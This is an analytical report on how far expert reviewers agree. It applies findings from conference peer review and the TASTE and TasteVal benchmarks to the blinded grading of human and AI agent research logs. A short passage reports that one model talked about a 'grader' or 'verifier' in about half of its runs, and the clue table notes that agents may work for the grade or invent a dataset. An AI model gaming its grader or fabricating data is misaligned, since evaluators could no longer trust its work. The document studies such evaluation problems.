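No conference seems to have repeated the two-committee experiment since 2021, but two studies from 2026 used ICLR's public scores to estimate what a second committee would have decided. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) estimates that 20–25% of decisions between 2017 and 2025 would have changed, with no clear trend. These figures may be too low. When Huang tested the method against NeurIPS 2021, assuming four reviewers per paper, it predicted that the committees would disagree on 21.9% of papers, but they actually disagreed on 26.6%.

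Huang used final scores, which reviewers can revise after seeing one another's reviews. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) used the scores from before the discussion and estimated that the correlation between two readings of the same paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027. In the paper's simulation, new reviewers would accept only 47% of the papers accepted in 2027, compared with 32% if they chose at random.

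Reviewers' scores for a single paper varied slightly less in 2025 than in 2023, but the estimated variance between papers fell by a third because fewer papers stood out. Reliability therefore depends on the work being graded as well as on the reviewers. In 2027, ICLR also had fewer reviews per paper and four rating levels instead of six, and those changes caused most of that year's loss of reliability in the simulation. With so few possible averages, 21% of the simulated papers tied exactly at the cutoff. A review of agent runs with two graders and a coarse scale would have the same trouble ranking agents.

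Discussion brings reviewers closer together, but it may not make them more accurate. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of a paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 by the end of the review process. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated similar score changes without adding any new information about the papers, the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real rebuttals can correct a mistaken review, and the public scores don't show how often that happened. At NeurIPS 2021, however, the correlation between the two committees was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after. Grades recorded before discussion are therefore a better measure of agreement about agent runs than grades recorded after it.

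### From papers to decisions

Experts will probably agree more about how an agent interpreted a result than about the quality of a whole paper, because a decision inside a run is much smaller and its context is often clearer. For example, reviewers can check the agent's conclusion at hour 10 of the invented run with a short calculation. A conference reviewer has to combine rigour, novelty, clarity and significance into one number, and Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers differ partly because they weigh these qualities differently. Judging an agent's choice of hypothesis is more like reviewing a paper, so agreement about it may be just as low.

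Conferences also struggle to find suitable reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues note that conferences match papers to reviewers automatically, and that many reviewers are inexperienced or work in other areas. Organisers who recruit specialists for a single run can avoid some of these problems. Seniority may matter less, since agreement varied by less than 1% between career stages in the study of telescope proposals, which astronomers judge before any results exist.

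Log reviewers may disagree because each has to reconstruct what the agent knew. One reviewer may notice a remark at hour 9 that one pair of models is not enough evidence, while another skims past it. Some of the split decisions at NeurIPS 2021 similarly arose because one committee found an incorrect proof or close earlier work that the other had missed. Reviewers are likely to miss things more often in a log of millions of words. Doctors who judge colleagues' past decisions from patient records face the same difficulty. Giving every reviewer the same short file of evidence for each decision should raise agreement, but if the file leaves something out, they will all miss it.

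Agreement also depends on the mix of decisions, so a team can't assume that a figure from someone else's runs applies to its own. At least two people should grade a sample of the decisions independently.

### How many reviewers a run needs

Averaging the grades of several reviewers cancels out some of their individual errors. If one reviewer has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability R of the average of k reviewers:

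R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the correlation between two reviewers' scores is r = 0.3, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of four reviewers' scores a reliability of 1.2 / 1.9 ≈ 0.63. The reliability is 2.7 / 3.4 ≈ 0.79 with nine reviewers and 3.0 / 3.7 ≈ 0.81 with ten, so it takes ten to pass 0.8.

| Reliability of one reviewer | Two reviewers | Four reviewers | Ten reviewers | Number needed to reach 0.8 |
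|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 (ICLR 2027, before discussion) | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 18 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 4 |

The value of 0.3 comes from applying the formula in reverse to NeurIPS 2021. Huang calculates from the correlation between committees that one reviewer's reliability is about 0.26 if each committee had four reviewers, or 0.32 if it had three.

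The reliability a team needs depends on the purpose of the review. Judging a single run requires the whole panel. To compare two agents over 30 runs each, two reviewers per run may be enough, because individual errors also average out across runs. This works only if the team rotates its reviewers, because a harsh reviewer who grades every run by one agent lowers that agent's average no matter how many runs there are.

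The 2014 data don't fit the formula well. Cortes and Lawrence's estimate of 0.50 for one reviewer, after correcting for harshness, implies that two committees of three should correlate at 0.75. They actually correlated at 0.55, which corresponds to about 0.29 for one reviewer. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced one another, so some of their agreement didn't extend to the other committee. Huang suggests this as one explanation for the similar gap in the ICLR estimates.

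### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent, which they won't be if the reviewers share a school of thought. If they all came from labs that distrust any result without five repeats, they would all mark the agent down for its small first test at hour 6, although starting small is ordinary practice elsewhere. Their close agreement would then look like evidence that they were right. Cortes and Lawrence give the extreme case of two committees that both accept papers based on the number of references, which would make their decisions consistent but wrong.

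Suppose that 30% of the variance in grades reflects the quality of the decisions, 10% reflects the outlook that the panel shares, and 60% is individual error. Two members of this panel correlate at 0.4, so the formula gives a reliability of 0.87 for ten of them. But the share of the variance in their average grade that reflects quality is only

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10 + 0.60 / 10) ≈ 0.65.

Suppose two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.4 if they come from the same school and at 0.3 if they come from unrelated schools. The average score of ten reviewers who all come from unrelated schools would have a reliability of 0.81. If all the reviewers come from the same school, reliability can't exceed 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 however many there are, because averaging doesn't remove an outlook they all share. Organisers can check for this problem by recruiting from several schools and comparing agreement within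 and between them.

AI models are another possible source of shared errors. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) found that eight AI reviewers together scored conference papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and that the AI reviewers' errors were two to four times as correlated as the human reviewers' errors. Many human reviewers now use these models too. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a survey after the ICML 2026 conference in which 22.5% of respondents whom the organisers had forbidden to use a language model had used one anyway.

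Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, measured how often two reviews of the same ICLR paper raise the same problems. The overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027, while the average number of new problems added by a third review fell from 6.12 to 5.46. Two reviewers may name the same problem because it is real, so more overlap doesn't prove that their errors have become more alike. In a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, allowing limited use of language models barely changed the scores. However, two log reviewers who rely on the same model's summary of a run could easily overlook the same decision, so organisers should record which tools each reviewer used.

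## Whether disagreement is noise or a difference in taste

Individual opinions about particular papers accounted for about 45% of the variance in the NeurIPS 2014 scores. Some of these opinions were presumably slips the same reviewer would not repeat, such as a misread table. Others may reflect lasting differences in what reviewers consider good research. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) describes the same distinction in modeling human ratings, between treating a rating as a faulty report of what the rater really thinks and treating it as a valid judgment from a population whose members differ.

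Suppose six reviewers grade decision 1 in the invented run, where the agent picked the boldest of three hypotheses. Three give it a 4 and three give it a 2. If the differences are noise, the average of 3 is a better estimate of the decision's quality than any single grade, and another panel would probably average close to 3. But if three of the reviewers always favour bold hypotheses and the other three always favour cautious ones, the average matches neither group's view. A panel with five bold reviewers and one cautious one would give 3.7, and the reverse would give 2.3. Even with more reviewers, the average would still depend on whom the organisers recruit.

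### Separating the parts

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein offer a way to split up disagreement in their 2021 book *Noise*, which Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, summarize for cancer doctors. Level noise is the difference in general severity between judges. Pattern noise is the difference in how they react to particular cases. Part of the pattern is occasion noise, which comes from passing causes such as fatigue or time pressure. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. With noise measured as a standard deviation, the parts add up as squares:

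mean squared error = bias² + noise²

noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

The book counts all of this variation as unwanted, including stable differences between judges. That makes sense when doctors assess patients with identical tumours. It is less obvious that every competent researcher should give a bold hypothesis the same grade, so a log review needs to separate consistent differences between reviewers from changes in the same reviewer's grades from one occasion to the next.

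To separate taste from noise, every reviewer grades the same decisions, then grades some of them again a few weeks later in disguised form. Differences between the reviewers' average grades show level noise. If a reviewer is unusually generous to a decision both times, that is stable taste, but if the generosity disappears the second time, it was occasion noise. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* applied this design to artworks and faces, with the same judges rating the same items in two sessions.

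The simplest test compares how well raters agree with themselves and with each other. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, the same person's two ratings of how masculine or feminine an unfamiliar face looked correlated at 0.87, and two different people's ratings at 0.79. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that about 91% of the stable variation was shared. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37, so only about 60% was shared. For voices, *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* attributes between 59% and 75% of the stable variation to private taste, depending on the type of singing or speech. These figures come from ratings of faces and voices, not research, so they show only that the test can give very different results.

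Nobody can run this test on the NeurIPS 2014 scores, because the reviewers didn't grade the same paper twice. Individual opinions contributed a variance of 1.27 to those scores, and differences between papers contributed 1.28. Leaving aside general harshness, private taste's share of the stable variation could be anywhere from 0% to about 50%. It would be 0% if all of the variance from individual opinions were occasion noise, and 1.27 / (1.27 + 1.28) ≈ 50% if all of it were lasting opinion.

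A log review could do better with four reviewers who each grade 40 decisions and later grade ten of them again. That gives 40 repeated grades. If these correlate at 0.6 with the originals, the 95% interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.77, which is wide but rules out a correlation near 0 or 1. The repeated decisions should include difficult ones, because grades for easy decisions will hardly vary. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats item difficulty as a separate source of error, alongside raters' stable tendencies and the noise of a particular session.

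It is hard to disguise a repeated decision. The organisers can rename the dataset and the model and shift the hours, but a specialist may still recognise an unusual experiment and repeat the earlier grade from memory, as many of Baron and Hershey's students did. The specialist's grades would then look more consistent than they should, and noise could be mistaken for a difference in taste. The organisers could instead use a second decision with the same structure, but the grades might then differ because the two cases really are different.

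### How TASTE collected its judgments

TASTE, the August 2026 benchmark of preferences between AI safety proposals, has some of the best evidence on why researchers disagree about research. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. These researchers graded 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, three for each of 45 prompts that described a research need. One prompt was written as if from a team whose defences did well on security benchmarks but failed against new attacks.

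Four researchers reviewed the proposals for each prompt. Working alone, each gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time researcher) and rated their confidence in the set as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. They spent only about six minutes per proposal working alone and four in discussion.

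Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preferences between proposals with those of the two researchers in the other pair. This is a good test of discussion because one partner persuading the other can't by itself raise agreement with people outside the conversation. The table shows how often the two sides preferred the same proposal when comparing proposals written for the same prompt (chance is 50%).

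| | Weak confidence | Medium | Strong | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 56% | 49% | 59% | 53% |
| After discussion | 46% | 42% | 68% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, which combines the effects of discussion and of keeping only strong-confidence judgments. Across all judgments, agreement fell from 53% to 49% after discussion. Among strong-confidence judgments it rose from 59% to 68%, but these figures come from only 70 and 58 comparisons, and the difference is about one standard error even if every comparison was independent. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons, and that person's agreement with outsiders rose only from 59% to 62%. The larger gains came from six others with two to eight comparisons each.

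The researchers also restated their confidence after talking, so the 59% and the 68% describe different sets of judgments. They may have learned from the discussion which of their opinions other people would share, without their opinions becoming more alike. This would explain why agreement rose for strong-confidence judgments and fell for the rest.

### Discussion against simple averaging

If disagreement is mostly noise, averaging two people's private scores should remove some of it without a conversation. Baig and colleagues tested this by averaging each strong-confidence researcher's first scores with their partner's. Agreement with the other pair was 57% for the averaged scores, 59% for the researcher's own first scores, and 68% after discussion. They conclude that discussion adds information that individual feedback lacks.

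That may be right, but averaging had little chance of showing a benefit here. If the scores are normally distributed, 59% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between two researchers, and averaging two people with that correlation should raise agreement with a third only to about 61%. A result of 57% from 44 comparisons, with a standard error of more than seven points, is compatible with that small gain, so it can't be used to distinguish noise from taste. A stronger test would compare averaging with discussion on every pair in a set of proposal pairs chosen in advance, regardless of the confidence people reported afterwards.

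### What the filters leave out

Agreement was higher when a researcher saw a large difference between the proposals. Among strong-confidence judgments made after discussion, agreement was 68% overall and 83% when the gap was at least two points. The 83% is based on 18 comparisons, so its 95% interval runs from about 61% to 94%. Four researchers judging three pairs of proposals for each of 45 prompts could produce up to 540 judgments, but only 19 met both conditions.

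To get more pairs, Baig and colleagues also compared proposals from different prompts. Often no outside researcher had scored both proposals, so they drew one outside score for each, sometimes from different people. For these pairs, the two-point gap raised agreement from 64% to 79%. Four proposals dominated the resulting 166 pairs, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances. The final benchmark has 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%. Without the four common proposals, 52 pairs remain and agreement is about 70%. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which an outside researcher had scored both proposals.

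These filters suit a benchmark, which needs questions with a clear answer. But the 77% is a poor guide to how often experts agree about research in general, because the filters keep the easy cases. The 53% for unfiltered first judgments is fairer to compare with the roughly 60% that conference scores imply. In a log review, a similar filter would discard the close decisions that the organisers most need an expert to judge.

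The benchmark also depends heavily on two researchers, whose preferences supply 38 and 27 of the 92 answers. In 16 of the pairs, most outside comparisons favoured the proposal not chosen in the answer key. A different panel might therefore have produced a different answer key and a different ranking of AI models. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* found that noise in human labels can significantly change the measured performance of both people and AI systems.

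### What the researchers disagreed about

The team's recordings of the discussions give a more direct way to compare the two readings. Fable 5 summarized 129 disagreements, listed the causes and assigned each disagreement a main cause. The last two columns below are inferences about what each cause would mean for a repeated grade.

| Main cause | Share | Would the same person repeat the grade? | What could settle it |
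|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Probably not | Rereading |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Hard to say | A clearer text |
| Unclear how well the proposal answers the prompt | 5% | Hard to say | A clearer rubric |
| One didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Yes, until someone mentions it | A literature search |
| Different empirical expectations | 23% | Yes | An experiment |
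| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Yes | No experiment |
| Other | 19% | Unknown | Unknown |

Errors, either misreading or ignorance of earlier work, account for 26% of the disagreements, and faults in the materials account for another 11%. The two largest causes, which together account for 44%, don't look like noise. In one discussion, a researcher gave the top rank to a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) leave detectable traces, because it was the simplest first step. The researcher's partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another proposal. Both understood the text, and they kept their rankings after talking.

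The table also shows that the repeat test can count stable errors as taste. Someone who doesn't know of an earlier paper will give the same inflated grade every time. Empirical expectations can also be stable but wrong. If one researcher thinks a training technique will carry over to larger models and another doubts it, at most one of them is right, even if nobody yet knows which. Only the 21% about weights is clearly taste in the sense that no further fact would settle it.

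These shares are rough, because the paper gives no error rate for the AI model's labels and the transcripts probably understate how much disagreement is due to chance. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), which concerns ratings of toxic online comments, lists true randomness as one of four broad causes of disagreement. Randomness is hard to find in a conversation because a person who has to defend a score of 4 will usually think of a reason for it, even if they would have given a 3 the day before.

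### Longer discussions of philosophical arguments

TASTE's researchers spent only minutes on each proposal, so they may have had too little time to judge it closely. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process. Raters score 951 critiques of texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. They score each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including strength (how well it attacks a point), centrality (how much that point matters) and overall quality.

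To test agreement, four raters scored the same 52 critiques, and two others scored some of them. They first rated independently, then discussed their ratings for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They were told not to change a rating just because others disagreed. On a combined measure of the gaps between ratings, the raters' distance from the final group average fell from between 0.081 and 0.127 to between 0.058 and 0.069. In the vast majority of large disagreements, the raters ended within 0.3 of one another.

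The convergence is harder to interpret than TASTE's figures, because Cooper and colleagues measured it within the group that had talked. The final average also includes each rater's final score, which automatically brings the two somewhat closer. But one result suggests that some of the disagreement was error. Before any discussion, the main rater rechecked most of her scores with AI models' ratings available, and her average distance from the final group scores fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She had made some of the original ratings under earlier versions of the rubric, so not all of that improvement came from catching mistakes. She thought the second look had helped much more than the AI ratings. Organisers of a log review could ask every reviewer to recheck large or unusual grades before meeting the other reviewers.

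Three large disagreements remained after the meetings. They were about how to interpret a text, whether a thought experiment was intuitively convincing, and whether the original argument had already taken the critic's point into account. But raters who held opposite views on one critique's conclusion largely agreed about the critique's strength. Log reviewers could also try to judge reasoning separately from its conclusion, as Nguyen did when he faulted an inference whose result he believed.

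Some differences came from the rubric. Four people rated the strength of one critique of approval voting at 0.55, 0.63, 0.67 and 0.94, but their overall grades were all between 0.27 and 0.35. The rater who gave 0.94 scored the critique's centrality low. Cooper and colleagues say it is often unclear whether an objection is strong but minor or weak but important, so they recommend using the product of the two scores. Similarly, in the invented run, one reviewer might blame decision 2, the single small test, and another might blame decision 3, the conclusion drawn from it. They would grade both decisions differently while describing the same fault, and the organisers could easily mistake this for a difference in taste.

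### Discussing without conforming

Discussion can correct a misreading, but it can also lead reviewers to copy the most confident or senior person. Wahid and colleagues worry that hospital meetings about cancer cases spread errors this way, and suggest that doctors record their recommendations beforehand. If reviewers grade privately before they talk, they can still give in later, but the organisers can see who changed their grade and in which direction.

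Two established methods go further by having experts answer more than once. In Delphi, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, experts answer alone, a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers without names, and the experts answer again, often for several rounds. They never have to face one another, but they may still drift towards the middle of the summary. In IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts study the question, give private estimates, discuss the differences, and then give second private estimates, which the coordinator combines. They don't have to reach a consensus. Baig and colleagues describe their procedure as similar to IDEA.

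IDEA doesn't reliably bring experts' estimates closer together. *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis* reports on seven experts who estimated the risks of disease for birds released into the wild. Between the two rounds, disagreement rose for nine of the 20 quantities, fell for seven and stayed the same for four. The discussions may still have helped, because an expert who learns of a neglected risk may move away from the others and closer to the truth. We can't tell from the spread alone whether that happened.

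In a log review that adapted these methods, each reviewer would grade alone and quote the lines of the log that support the grade. The coordinator would then circulate the quotations without names or grades, which should catch most misreadings before anyone has a position to defend. The reviewers would discuss only the decisions on which they differ by at least two points, regrade them privately and give a reason for every change. A good reason would refer to evidence in the log, such as a remark at hour 9 that the reviewer had missed, rather than to how sure the others seemed.

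To measure conformity, the organisers need two groups that discuss the same decisions separately. If agreement rises within each group but not between them, the members have probably moved towards one another instead of towards a standard that outsiders share. Separate groups may also give better answers. Baig and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Joaquín Navajas and others, which found that combining the results of a few small debates was more accurate than averaging a large crowd.

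### How to report the grades

A mean is a good summary when repeated grades show that most of the disagreement is noise. Otherwise it hides too much, because six grades of 3 and an even split between 2 and 4 have the same mean. The simplest improvement is to publish every grade. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) argues for keeping raters' separate perspectives when they judge arguments. However, six published grades don't show whether the reviewers would split the same way on a second reading.

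Another option is to report a separate score for each school of thought, such as 4 from reviewers who favour bold hypotheses and 2 from those who favour cautious ones. The organisers have to define the schools before they see the grades, perhaps by asking each reviewer how much of a budget an agent should risk on an unlikely idea. If they instead use the grades to sort reviewers into a generous group and a harsh one, the two scores will differ even when all the disagreement is noise.

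When reviewers disagree about how much each component should count, they can grade the components separately and leave the weighting to the reader. Suppose they all give a hypothesis 5 for importance and 2 for tractability. A reader who puts 70% of the weight on importance and 30% on tractability gets an overall score of 4.1, and one who reverses the weights gets 2.9. These scores differ only because of the weights, and the report can show exactly how the overall score depends on them.

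Forecasts are the way to handle disagreements about what an experiment would find. One reviewer might defend decision 1 because they think the bold hypothesis had a 60% chance of being right, while another puts it at 15%. Both can forecast whether five pairs of models would show an average gain of at least two points, and the organisers can then run the test, which takes 20 processor-hours. The usual score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the gain appears and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. With forecasts of 60% and 15%, the reviewers would score 0.16 and 0.72 if the gain appears, and 0.36 and 0.02 if it doesn't. After several dozen such forecasts, the organisers would know whose expectations deserve more weight.

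## Blinded grading of human and AI research

Readers can learn little from a mean grade of 2.9 for an agent's decisions unless they know what human researchers would get on the same scale. Mixing human runs in with the agents' runs provides that reference point. TASTE lacked one because an AI model wrote every proposal that Baig and colleagues gave the graders, who had to compare them with human work from memory. The team had 93 human-written proposals but used them only as raw material for prompts.

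Human runs can also show whether reviewers are harsher or kinder to AI work, if only some reviewers know who the author is. Suppose blinded reviewers give human decisions an average of 3.4 and agents' decisions 2.9, while informed reviewers give them 3.5 and 2.6. The gap is 0.5 points among blinded reviewers and 0.9 among informed ones, so knowing the author adds 0.4 points. The shadow evaluations don't allow this calculation because all their graders knew that an AI had written the papers.

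### Blinding at the level of ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) is the best model for such a study. Other researchers later carried out ideas from the paper. The AI system it tested is now out of date, and so are the scores, but the design is still a useful guide.

Forty-nine researchers in natural language processing each wrote a proposal for a new prompting method. They had ten days, spent 5.5 hours on average and received $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best ideas. For each human idea, the AI system wrote one on the same topic, so that differences in topic would not affect the scores. The first author also picked AI ideas by hand from the system's output to form a third set. Seventy-nine researchers, 24 of whom had also written ideas, wrote 298 reviews, spending about 32 minutes on each. Every reviewer saw at least one human idea and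 one AI idea, and nobody reviewed their own.

To hide who wrote each proposal, the team first gave people and the AI the same template, with fields for the problem, the method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal in one style, and the first author checked each human proposal to make sure the rewrite had kept its content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

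Length may still have hinted at which proposals were AI-written. The human proposals averaged 902 words and the AI proposals 1,186. If the rewriting left these lengths roughly unchanged, a reviewer who labelled every proposal over about 1,040 words as AI would have been right about 72% of the time. The judges in the small test evidently did not do this, but a word limit would have ruled it out.

| Criterion (1–10) | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by hand |
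|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

When the team counted each idea once instead of each review, the unpicked AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas only on novelty. Reviewers also agreed little. The team split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half sorted them the same way. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 66.0% for papers at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for papers on language models at ICLR 2024. Blinding removes one source of bias, but it doesn't make reviewers agree, and Si and colleagues found in their 2025 study that the blinded scores weren't a good guide to how the ideas would turn out.

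The human novelty score of 4.84 is for fairly typical ideas written to a deadline. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The organisers of a log review also have to choose whether to compare agents with typical or excellent human runs, because an agent that beats typical runs may lose to excellent ones.

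### What gives the author away in a log

A log gives graders far more clues about whether a human or an AI did the work than a thousand-word proposal does. In TasteVal, human experts and models worked on the same eight tasks. The best human run on each task included 49 proposed experiments on average, while Opus 5.5 proposed 24. Jaffe and Sherburn also let both humans and models ask an AI assistant how an experiment was progressing. Humans asked questions in all 24 of their runs, with a median of 28 questions. Models did so in only 69% of their runs, with a median of 4.

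Some models also write about being graded. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Fable 5.1 discussed a "grader" or "verifier" in about half of the 16 runs they examined. In one run, it remarked that "every participant" would run into the same problem. They found no such remarks in 16 runs by GPT-6 Astra.

The table lists the main clues, with a remedy for each where there is one.

| Clue | How it shows | Remedy | Cost of the remedy |
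|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | An agent works through the night, while a person's log has gaps for sleep | Replace clock times with the share of the budget spent | Reviewers can't grade the use of time |
| Tool-call format | An agent's commands come in a fixed structure | Convert every log into one list of actions, files read and results | Small, if the list is complete |
| Prose style | Agents write full explanations, people leave abbreviations and typos | Set a word limit and rewrite everything in one style | Doubts and stated reasons may disappear |
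| Number of experiments | In TasteVal, the best people ran about twice as many as the best model | Show one decision at a time, with only the results that bear on it | Reviewers can't see the overall pattern of the search |
| Talk of graders | The author mentions a verifier or a score | Cut the remarks | Reviewers may miss that the author was working for the grade |
| Kinds of error | An agent invents a dataset, a person submits a half-written request by accident | None for errors that reviewers must grade | – |

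The last row is the hardest to deal with, because the clue is sometimes the decision itself. A reviewer who knows that Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments in TasteVal will suspect an AI whenever a log shows no repeats. The organisers can't remove this clue from the log, because skipping repeats is a choice the reviewer is supposed to grade. If agents and people make different decisions, some reviewers will be able to tell them apart however carefully the organisers edit the logs.

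### What a common style can destroy

Rewriting can remove evidence that reviewers need. If the agent in the invented run wrote at hour 9, "one pair can't settle this, moving on anyway", a rewriting model might turn that into "The comparison used one pair of models." The new sentence is accurate, but it omits the best evidence that the agent knew the test was too small.

Rewriting can also make a hurried note look like careful analysis. A person might write "weird, prob noise, rerun?", which in a tidier style could become "The researcher considered whether random variation explained the result and whether to repeat the test."

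Si and colleagues guarded against this in their 2024 study by checking each human proposal by hand, about 44,000 words in total, which one person can read in a few days. A whole agent log is far too long to check this way, but the short file of evidence on each decision can be checked. The organisers can rewrite that file, keeping the original wording of any log lines that might affect a grade, and have someone who isn't grading confirm that the rewrite preserves every number, doubt and stated reason.

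Organisers can measure how much rewriting files to hide the author distorts their grades. One group of reviewers grades the original files and another grades the rewritten ones, and the organisers tell both groups who the author is. If they told neither group, reviewers of the originals might recognise the author from the wording, and the difference in grades would then reflect both the rewriting and their knowledge of the author.

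### TasteVal's shared format

TasteVal avoids much of the rewriting because people and models work in the same format from the start. Both describe their experiments in words to the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, which isn't told whether a person or a model wrote the instructions. One monitoring program rejects descriptions that contain code or leave research decisions to the coding agent. Another rejects reports that interpret the results or suggest a next step. The human experts weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

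The resulting record suits blind grading well. It consists of plain-language descriptions of what to run and why, and reports that the same model wrote for everyone. This largely removes tool-call format and coding style as clues to whether a human or an AI did the research. The remaining clues are the prose of the descriptions, the number of experiments and the rejections. The monitor rejected 5.6 descriptions per run for the best human experts and 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Organisers could leave out the rejected descriptions, three quarters of which, in the human runs, were too vague to carry out. They would also have to leave out the models' private reasoning, since the human runs have no equivalent.

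Jaffe and Sherburn scored the runs by their results and report no blind grading of the logs by experts. Nobody else seems to have published such a grading by early December 2026. Outsiders would need Jaffe and Sherburn's help to do one, because the two keep the tasks secret to stop future models from training on them. Knowing when to stop is also important, but these logs can't show whether a person or a model would have known, because researchers had to use the whole computing budget.

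### Two comparisons from autumn 2026

In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compares proposals by AI models with the published work of James Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics and Hall's former advisor. In the test, called SnyderBench, nineteen models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, were given summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers, and each wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics. Graders saw pairs of proposals, one written by a model and one condensed from a Snyder paper. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly and which study would teach more about something important.

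The graders were AI models and PhD candidates in American politics. The comparison was blind, and Hall and Myers chose human graders who didn't know Snyder's work well. The models that wrote the AI proposals had also seen Snyder's papers as examples, which should have made the two kinds of proposal look more alike. But each pair contained one human and one AI proposal, so a grader who realised this could identify both from a single clue. Age could be such a clue, since Snyder published many of the papers decades ago.

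GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but almost every leading model released since January 2026 has done better than Snyder on design. This result needs caution because Snyder's designs had to work with existing data, while nobody has carried out the models' proposals. Most models still lost to Snyder on the importance of their questions, but this result is weak because the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better.

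The second comparison is between human and AI reviews of other people's research. For *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) collected 134 human reviews of 124 draft papers from a Harvard service that pays experts well for detailed comments. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judged each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that three former editors of leading journals also judged ten random pairs side by side, without knowing who wrote the reviews.

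The AI reviews ranked higher in 87 to 100% of pairs, overall and in every area of review. According to a Chinese news report, Sina's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), the editors favored the AI reviews in 26 of 30 judgments. If all 30 were independent, the 95% interval would be about 70% to 95%. The real uncertainty is larger because the editors judged the same ten pairs.

Even with the names hidden, an editor may recognize AI writing by its style, since an editor in 2026 has probably read plenty of AI-written reviews. King and Worthington were more worried about the AI judge, because language models can prefer text that other models wrote. To test for this, they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and they report that the AI reviews came out ahead on every measure they could construct. But they rewrote only the human reviews, so any damage from the rewriting would have affected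 only that side. Si and colleagues rewrote both the human and the AI proposals.

### Testing whether the blinding held

The simplest test is to ask reviewers to guess the author. Clinical trials have the same problem, because patients and doctors may work out who is getting the real drug, and yet most trials never check, according to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*. The usual measure is an index that Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed in 2004. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, explain how to calculate it. For each group, it is the share of correct guesses minus the share of wrong ones, and "don't know" answers count in the total:

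blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers

Suppose reviewers read 50 files from agent runs and 50 from human runs. The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, 0 if right and wrong guesses are equal in number, and −1 if everyone guesses wrongly.

| | Guessed AI | Guessed human | Don't know | Blinding index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 28 | 12 | 10 | (28 − 12) / 50 = 0.32 |
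| Human runs | 22 | 18 | 10 | (18 − 22) / 50 = −0.08 |

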